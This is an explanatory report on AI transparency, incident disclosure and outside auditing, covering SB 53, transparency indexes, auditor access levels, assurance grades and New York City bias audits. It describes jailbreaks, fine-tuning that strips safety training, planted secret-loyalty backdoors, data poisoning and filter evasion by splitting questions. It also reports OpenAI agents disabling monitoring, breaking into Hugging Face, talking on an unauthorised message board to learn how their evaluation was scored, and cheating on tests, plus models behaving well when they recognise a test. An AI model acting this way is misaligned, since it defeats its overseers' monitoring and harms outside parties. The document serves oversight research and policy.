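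The gap between 80 incidents and 27 does not by itself show that OpenAI broke SB 53. Under that law, loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Even then, the company reports it to the state, not the public. A company could therefore lawfully leave out many such incidents, as long as its public statements didn't mislead people about the danger.

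### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to measure how much AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on. The index has had three editions since 2023.

A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 covered how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

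Seven companies prepared their own reports for that edition, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the scores by an average of nearly 10 points.

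| Edition | Companies | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 | 95 |

Companies changed less than the drop in 2025 suggests. The average for the nine companies in both of the last two editions fell only from about 55 to 49. Much of the remaining difference comes from four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged less than 22. The researchers had also replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter.

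Some companies did become more secretive, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, but IBM's rose from 64 to 95.

IBM's score also raises the 2025 average. The median company, OpenAI, scored 35. Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned about a quarter of the points for computing power and for data on how people use their models. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data.

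A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe or that its statements are true. One indicator measures whether a company has disclosed the level of risk it would consider unacceptable, and a reckless threshold can earn the same point as a cautious one. A company can also earn some points by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming who does.

IBM earned a point for publishing its model's scores on a test of harmful behaviour, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 (higher is better). The researchers checked whether IBM had published results but did not rerun the test. The scores they quote are labelled Granite 3.0, but they were assessing Granite 3.3. There may be a good reason for this, but a buyer would want to know which model was tested.

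The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest, partly because they could include facts that no outsider would have found.

### The AI Agent Index

A system card for a model may reveal little about an agent built on it, because the agent also has tools, permissions and instructions. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first edition of *The AI Agent Index* to help fill this gap, using public information on deployed agents and correspondence with their developers. They found plenty about what the agents could do, but little about safety and how developers managed risks.

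The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used and highly autonomous products. Its six categories are legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It is a catalogue and doesn't give companies a total score, so its results can't be put in the same table as the other index's. It again found that most developers shared little about safety. A blank entry under "evaluation" might mean that the developer ran no tests, or that it ran tests but didn't disclose them. The index leaves out smaller products by design, and an agent that a company builds for its own use probably wouldn't appear.

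### Can publication discipline companies?

Supporters of disclosure hope that customers and critics will reward careful companies and pressure careless ones, without the government writing detailed technical rules. This works only if what companies publish is accurate and comparable, and if someone acts on it.

A company's statement can be true and still mislead. OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect customer data, whereas Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but anyone who read only OpenAI's could easily conclude that no company's customer data was affected. The best reason to trust what companies publish is that lying in public is risky, because their own staff may know the truth. SB 53 strengthens this deterrent by protecting employees who work on severe risks if they report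 violations to the authorities. That should discourage outright lies, but it will do less to prevent true but misleading statements or to reveal faults that nobody in the company has noticed.

Companies' disclosures are hard to compare because each company chooses what to measure and how to report it. In 2024 Meta said it had trained a model on 16,000 chips. For the next edition of the index, it reported 7.38 million hours of chip use instead, which doesn't show the number of chips. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the public needs "standardized" reporting, but the law lets each company design its own framework and tests.

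This problem is probably easier to solve than inaccuracy. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and the companies' answers became more alike. The EU's template should also make disclosures about training data more alike. Common tests would help buyers more, though companies might then train their models to pass them.

The evidence is mixed on whether anyone uses the information. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. But the sample is small, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have lost many customers because of its secrecy. Wan and colleagues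 gave it 35 points in the same edition that describes it as the world's most valuable private company.

Disclosure can be useful even if only a few journalists, researchers or prosecutors read it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Without that report, the state would have had a harder time learning about the problem.

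The same example shows why companies may prefer to publish less. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks can expose a company to lawsuits, whereas reporting impressive capabilities helps it sell. If prosecutors mostly pursue companies that admit to problems, other companies will learn not to report theirs. Compulsory disclosure reduces this disadvantage for honest companies, but only if the law requires them all to report unfavorable facts and somebody checks that the disclosures are complete.

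A more modest case for disclosure doesn't depend on markets. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as groundwork for future policy, and Singer and colleagues similarly hope that SB 53 will produce evidence for later laws. This case seems more realistic because lawmakers can learn from incomplete information and demand more when a gap looks suspicious. A hospital choosing between two screening tools can't compel a supplier to disclose more, though it can refuse to buy from one that won't answer its questions.

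## What outside examiners can see and test

A buyer or official who doubts a company's statements about a system can ask an outsider to examine it. How much the examiner can learn depends on access. Some examiners can only send the system questions and read its answers, while others can study the model's internal calculations or read the company's records.

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an examiner chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. With white-box access, the examiner can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. Grey-box access covers everything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built, tested and deployed its system. This includes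 training data, source code, internal test results and help from the company's staff.

| Access | Tests it makes possible | Faults that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Standard tests, comparisons of paired inputs, trial-and-error searches for inputs that cause failures | Rare failures, planted behaviour with an unknown trigger, abilities that safeguards suppress |
| Grey-box | Also measuring how close the model came to a different answer | Anything that the internal signals the company shares don't reveal |
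| White-box | Also calculating which inputs would make the model fail, studying its internal workings, retraining it to bring out suppressed abilities | Faults in the prompts, filters and settings around the model, and patterns nobody can yet interpret |
| Outside-the-box | Searching the training data, checking the company's own tests, tracing a fault to a decision | Anything the company withheld or never recorded, and most behaviour, unless the examiner can also run the system |

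Suppose an examiner gives the hospital's screening tool two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the tool outputs "yes" for both. With grey-box access, the examiner might see that the model gave "yes" a probability of 98% for one name and 55% for the other, a gap that could change decisions if the hospital became more selective. With white-box access, the examiner could look for patterns inside the model that track race or gender, as Karvonen and Marks did. The examiner might then find a possible cause in the software company's records, for instance that the company had fine-tuned the model on the past decisions of one biased employer.

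No single company in the hospital's supply chain could give an examiner all of this, because the weights of a rented model stay with the AI developer.

Researchers also classify types of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning a model on the examiner's own data as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box access, and Brundage and colleagues as outside-the-box access. Readers therefore learn little from an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access". OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends disclosing the system tested, its tools, the methods and resources the examiners used, and how they checked their results. Readers also need to know which internals the examiners could see.

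### The argument against relying on black-box tests

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit because a language model accepts so many possible inputs that examiners can try only a tiny fraction of them. Examiners have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss strange ones that no ordinary user would type.

Black-box examiners also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may have declined, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters because a thief who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

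Results can also mislead if the developer has trained the model on the test questions. Examiners can't rely on asking the model to explain its answers either, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers, as in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks.

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An examiner with the weights can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and then repeatedly choose changes that push the model towards a forbidden answer. Without the weights, the examiner has to estimate these effects from many queries. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open-source model, then tried them on the closed ones. Attackers can therefore benefit from white-box methods even when a company gives nobody white-box access.

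Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An examiner with only black-box access who tested the same model beforehand might have concluded that it couldn't help with harmful tasks.

Their most ambitious claim is that examiners could use a model's internals to show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Conversations with the chatbot could reveal this behavior but couldn't rule it out. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal calculations would be better evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to them.

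The evidence for this last claim is much weaker than the evidence about attacks and retraining. The auditor's method might fail to detect information that the model uses. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

Companies have argued that testing a system's inputs and outputs works better than inspecting it. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. The point is reasonable for source code, but it is a poor argument for withholding weights or training records, from which examiners can learn things that the code and ordinary testing would not show.

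Black-box access is enough for some questions. Gao and colleagues used only this access to measure racial gaps in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks discovered bias without the models' internals, which they needed only to locate and reduce it. An agency with a small budget would learn more by testing the hospital's tool on a few thousand realistic CVs than by obtaining a copy of the weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, similarly favours outside assessments that are "fit-for-purpose". But if the developer decides which access suits the purpose, it can rule out tests it wants to avoid.

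Black-box testing is weakest when a failure is rare or when somebody has deliberately hidden it.

### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Casper and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system. With the right assumptions, examiners can at least establish an upper bound on how often the system fails.

Suppose an examiner sends a chatbot 3,000 queries and finds no failures. Assume that the examiner drew the queries at random from real use, that the system treats them like any others, and that the examiner would recognise a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

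(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If a test finds no failures, an examiner can estimate the upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate by dividing three by the number of clean answers. After 3,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows about 100,000 failures if people use the chatbot 100 million times. To lower the limit to 100 failures, the examiner would need about three million clean answers.

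The test would also probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tries would be about 74%, but the same fault would cause about 10,000 failures in 100 million uses. Grey-box access can help. If the failure is a particular short answer, an examiner who can see the model's probabilities may detect the one-in-10,000 chance with a single query.

The limit applies only to the kinds of use the examiner sampled. Suppose that 5% of real conversations are in languages the examiner didn't test. The 3,000 clean answers give no information about those conversations, so the chatbot could in principle fail in all of them. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 5.1%, or about 5.1 million failures in 100 million uses.

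An examiner who asks a chatbot the same 30 questions 100 times each learns how consistently it handles those questions, but not how it would handle 3,000 different ones.

The calculation is also unreliable if the system can recognise a test. Suppose the chatbot recognises 80% of the test queries and behaves especially well on them. Only the other 600 show how it treats ordinary users, and 600 clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.5%, or 500,000 failures. If it recognises every test query, the result sets no limit on the failure rate. The examiner sees 3,000 clean answers in each case and may be unable to tell the cases apart.

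Charnock and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Access to a model's written reasoning can help examiners detect this, since the model may mention there that it suspects a test, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

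Attackers choose their queries deliberately. They may try thousands of phrasings to find one that gets past a filter, then share it with others. Examiners can search for such phrasings too, which is a better way to find serious faults than random sampling. But if they find none, they can't calculate a failure rate from that, because the result depends on how skilful they were and how long they looked.

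### What examiners have found with deeper access

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested black-box methods on models with a planted fault. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to secretly serve a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, for instance through violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. In new conversations designed to set off the behaviour, all three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time, compared with at most 1% when the views favoured a different politician.

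The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, such as questioning the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. None of them detected the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of conversation set off the behaviour but not which politician it favoured. Once the auditor knew the politician, the best detection rate was 17%, and many techniques still found nothing. An automated auditing agent, which held its own conversations with the models, also failed to tell them apart from ordinary models until it had nearly all the relevant facts.

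Each technique had only 30 tries per model at each level of knowledge, too few to rule out a detection rate of about 10%. But the techniques found nothing on any of the models at the three lowest levels of knowledge, so bad luck seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

The training data was much more revealing. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations and asked another AI model to rate 100 randomly chosen conversations for how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven with the highest rating came from the harmful set. When only one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating did, and a single such example could be enough to start an investigation.

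Real examiners might find it harder to spot such data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simpler kind of hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An examiner who took 100 documents at random from a collection of ten million would have about a 0.25% chance of finding any of those 250. The examiner would need to screen the whole collection, and might still miss examples that a careful attacker had written to look harmless.

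Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their models, so their experiment does not show that these would succeed where black-box methods failed. They cite two earlier results that give some hope for white-box methods. In one, researchers partly recovered a model's hidden objective from its internal calculations, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. In the other, a simple statistical test on a model's internals could detect planted behaviour, though it may not work on a model trained to avoid detection.

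Some of the most useful evidence in 2026 came from reading companies' records and models' reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have investigated this, because customers couldn't use the internal models or see how the companies monitored them.

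After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The agents' main motive appeared to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face's own records could have shown the break-in but probably not the motive.

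Six days was not enough to find out why the agents had developed this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address its cause. That would require much more information about training, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

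### What examiners get in practice

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025. Most examiners had the same access as any customer. A few could test a model before its release, but rarely more than a few weeks before. Some pilots also provided limited internal documents, examples of the model's reasoning or a version of the model without safety training. Examiners rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals. Brundage and colleagues found only one case in which examiners had interviewed a staff member.

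Even black-box testing was often difficult. Companies limited how many queries examiners could send, and sometimes updated a model during an evaluation or replaced it with a weaker version when demand was high. Many also refused to promise not to train on the examiners' questions, and such training could make the questions useless for testing the next model.

Examiners also often had too little time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside examiners of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In their view, examiners with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But longer evaluations can delay a release, and the developer may change the model before testing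 ends.

METR's pilot with four companies went well beyond this. The companies could remove their own confidential information from the final report, but they had no right to approve it. They could also leave the pilot without METR telling the public, so readers know that four companies stayed to the end but not whether others dropped out. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither central nor easy to defend, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

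In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The examiners will work in a secure environment at OpenAI. The protocol provides for discussions with employees and a way to settle disputes.

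Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of examiners but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise to give them the same access as employees. The difference matters most when an examiner doesn't yet know what to look for. An employee who hears about a strange result can look through the logs and ask a colleague, whereas an examiner with a fixed list of questions may never hear about it.

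Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. How much the auditors can find will depend on whether they get the same access as an ordinary customer or something closer to METR's.

All these arrangements are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act gives officials some powers to demand access. The Commission can ask for access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. Once the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will be able to examine the data behind a recruitment tool. They can demand its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

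### Testing without the company's permission

Researchers who have no agreement with a company can test any product that is open to the public. They can ask questions that the company would never have paid anyone to ask, and they don't need its approval to publish. But they usually have to accept its terms of service, which often forbid users from getting around safeguards or working out how the system operates. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with a weapon may have to get around its safeguards.

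A company's software may not be able to distinguish an outside researcher from a criminal when both send the same requests, so the company may ban both. A ban can end a study halfway through, and the threat of one may discourage researchers from starting. The power to ban researchers also gives the company some control over who criticises it, even if it never bans anyone for criticism.

Breaking terms of service is not necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington held that merely breaking such terms would not violate the main American anti-hacking law. This makes a study of the hospital's tool with invented CVs less risky, at least in the United States. But the ruling did not stop a site from closing the researchers' accounts or suing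 them for breach of contract.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" that would give researchers more protection: AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Beers and Toner (2025) also support both protections in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue them could still suspend the accounts their studies depend on.

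Criminals could claim to be researchers. Companies could reduce this risk by asking a university or another independent body to approve researchers in advance. A company shouldn't make that choice alone, since it might exclude its critics. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, and they want victims to have someone to hold liable if research causes harm. Under such rules, a researcher who found a way around a weapons filter might have to tell the company privately and give it time to fix the fault before publishing.

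A safe harbour would let researchers study a chatbot without fear of losing their accounts, but it would not give them access to the chatbot's weights or training data, or to models that the company uses only internally.

### Inspecting a model without taking it away

The simplest way to examine a model without copying its weights is to visit the developer. Casper and colleagues compare such visits to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. The developer can provide a secure room and monitored computers, and require examiners to sign confidentiality agreements. During mergers, companies already let small "clean teams" study a rival's secrets while keeping those teams out of decisions where they could misuse what they learn.

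Examiners can also work remotely. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets the examiner send programs that run white-box tests on them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, because the examiner can run nearly any test but can't copy the model. It is difficult to decide which results to send back. Some combinations of internal signals could let someone reconstruct part of the weights, and even the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its design. A developer might therefore have a good reason to refuse a request, or might only claim to have one. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling such disputes.

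OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried to let examiners get answers from private data without seeing it. Beers and Toner describe two of its pilots. The first, in 2023, involved the French video site Dailymotion, which loaded a secure server with data on how strongly its algorithm had recommended each video to users. Researchers wrote and tested a program using made-up data in the same format. They then submitted the program with an explanation of what they wanted to find out, and after Dailymotion approved it, the program ran on the real data. The researchers received only the results, which showed that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

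The researchers' question was about a product in use, and Dailymotion avoided a lengthy legal review because nobody outside the company saw the data. But the researchers had to trust that Dailymotion had supplied complete and accurate data, and Dailymotion was willing to have this question answered.

The second pilot dealt with a harder problem, in which both sides have secrets. A government testing a model for knowledge of how to make biological weapons doesn't want to show the developer its questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute tried to solve this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the people who run the machine and can issue a certificate showing which program it ran.

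The institute supplied biology questions and a program to test the model on them, and Anthropic supplied the model. Both approved the program before it ran. The enclave prevented Anthropic from seeing the questions and the institute from seeing the model's weights. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

Neither side in the pilot had real secrets to lose, because the model was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that anyone can download, and the biology questions were public. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but using it on a frontier model would take much more engineering. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of tests only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on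 them for large models.

Anthropic could also read the institute's program, though not its questions. A developer might learn from such a program what the examiner was looking for. OpenMined has been working on a way to keep the program private too, but a company would then have to let code it couldn't read run on its model. The certificate also can't show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

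In both pilots, the company could refuse any question. Under the same rule, the company behind the hospital's software could let researchers compare applicants by race but not by age. Beers and Toner therefore want laws requiring companies to cooperate with important research. They cite a proposed American law under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to give approved researchers the data they need.

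These methods protect a company's secrets, but deeper access can also put other people at risk. Examiners sometimes need a version of a model with weaker safeguards to find out the worst it could do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests by two outside partners, and that some of these tests used lowered safeguards. Examiners testing such a model therefore need to secure the test environment as carefully as the developer would.

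## What an audit can establish

An examiner who has studied a system still has to reach a conclusion that other people can rely on. Companies and governments use the word "audit" for many kinds of examination, from a few calculations to months of work inside a company.

### One claim and four ways to check it

Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. If a developer says its filter blocks dangerous requests, an evaluator might send the filter 1,000 requests for help with weapons and report that it blocked 970. Judging whether 970 is good enough is not part of the evaluation.

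*Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true. The developer's claim is too vague to verify, because almost any filter blocks some dangerous requests. If the developer had said that the filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests in every product, a score of 970 would be strong evidence against the claim. The verifier would also need to check that every product uses the filter.

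In an *audit*, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Besides testing the filter, an auditor would find out who can switch it off, whether staff tested the latest version before release as company policy requires, and whether anyone reads the alerts.

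*Certification* shows only whether something meets a standard. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies examine the documentation and development of some high-risk AI systems, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). If a standard required filters to block 95% of a fixed list of requests, a filter that blocked 95% and one that blocked 99.9% would get the same certificate. Certificates are easy for buyers to use, but their value depends on the standard. The AI Act lets providers of recruitment tools assess their own products, so the hospital shouldn't assume that an outsider has examined a tool with the EU's CE mark.

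### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry one of four grades, the "AI Assurance Levels" they proposed in January 2026. The dates in the table are their estimates from that time. For levels 3 and 4, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Ready | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | Already | Staff may not follow the documents; the company may have undisclosed systems or be hiding something |
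| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, decision records | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 | Faults outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, full records of computing use, any document or employee | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
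| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus logs that reveal tampering and visits at short notice | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware tests, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

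The biggest difference is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, auditors look mainly for honest mistakes and carelessness, while from level 3 up they also try to catch deliberate deception. Suppose an engineer forgot to switch on the filter in one of the developer's smaller products. Level 1 auditors who examined only the main chatbot would miss this, but level 2 auditors would probably find it if their sample included that product.

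Now suppose the managers knew about the missing filter and left the product off the list they gave the auditors. Level 2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could easily be fooled. Level 3 auditors would see how the company used all its chips and should notice some running an undisclosed product. But they would still trust their own monitoring tools, so a company might deceive them by feeding those tools false data. Level 4 auditors would check the hardware as well. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the verification of arms control treaties and think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need it.

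They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Both recommended levels therefore depend on the company being honest. Relying on that honesty seems reasonable for now, because the higher levels aren't ready and a large deception would usually require many employees to keep quiet. But a good level 2 report is much better evidence that a company is careful than that it is truthful.

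The levels also combine features that don't always occur together. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026, it could read the agents' unedited reasoning and question nine researchers in some depth, but it had only six days and could not run the main model involved. The investigation exceeded level 1 in some ways and fell short of it in others.

Brundage and colleagues designed their scheme for developers of closed frontier models, so it wouldn't cover the hospital's software supplier. They argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. That seems too strict for hiring bias, because an auditor can test the assembled tool on realistic CVs. The argument is more convincing for deliberately hidden faults, such as the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests missed.

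### When a correct finding misleads

An audit can be right about what the auditors examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It can happen because a system changes after the audit, but a report can also be misleading on the day the auditors sign it.

Companies run many models, and the one an auditor examines may not be typical. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the July incident at OpenAI ran on an internal research model that was never meant to become a product. Only about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. An auditor could have written an accurate report on OpenAI's public models without learning that the internal one existed. Even a clear statement of scope is easy to overlook. A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) limits its assessment of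 Anthropic's risk report to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview.

Parts that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. If the developer's filter judges each conversation on its own, a user could split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Every test of a single conversation would show the filter working as intended. OpenAI's agents also became more dangerous once they could exchange messages. METR concluded that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the others would learn from the results. Many agents were already trying to cheat on their tests on their own, but someone who studied them one at a time would have badly underestimated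 the danger.

Security audits can go wrong in a similar way. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and a good filter while guarding its weights poorly. If someone stole the weights, the filter's good result would no longer mean much. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. The files were not model weights, but no test of Google's public products could have revealed the copying, because an employee doesn't need to break into a product to copy internal files.

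To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is expensive, and a narrow audit can still be useful if the auditors state prominently in their report what they left out.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 makes a narrow kind of audit compulsory. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotion have had to get a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

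The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people the tool selected by the number who applied to get the selection rate. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio.

Suppose 500 women and 400 men apply to the hospital, and its tool selects 25 of each:

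- selection rate for women: 25 / 500 = 5%
- selection rate for men: 25 / 400 = 6.25%
- impact ratio for women: 5 / 6.25 = 0.80

Auditors make the same comparison between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations of race and sex. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. If the tool had selected one more man and one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.74. With so few people selected, a ratio above or below 0.8 is weak evidence for or against discrimination.

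Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, what the law requires is closer to an evaluation than an audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, prefer to call it a "disparate impact" study, because it measures only one kind of bias and only by race and sex. It would not help the plaintiffs in the Workday case, who claim age discrimination.

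The calculation can also miss the decision that matters. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half the women and half the men do, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. If the hospital's recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, 45 could still be from men and 5 from women, and the ratio at that cut-off would be 0.09.

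In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 116, covering tools used or sold by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though nearly all of them use software to manage job applications.

The other 98% may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

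The published audits often revealed little about the employer. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the results an applicant reads may come mostly from other companies. When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data instead. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool treats real people.

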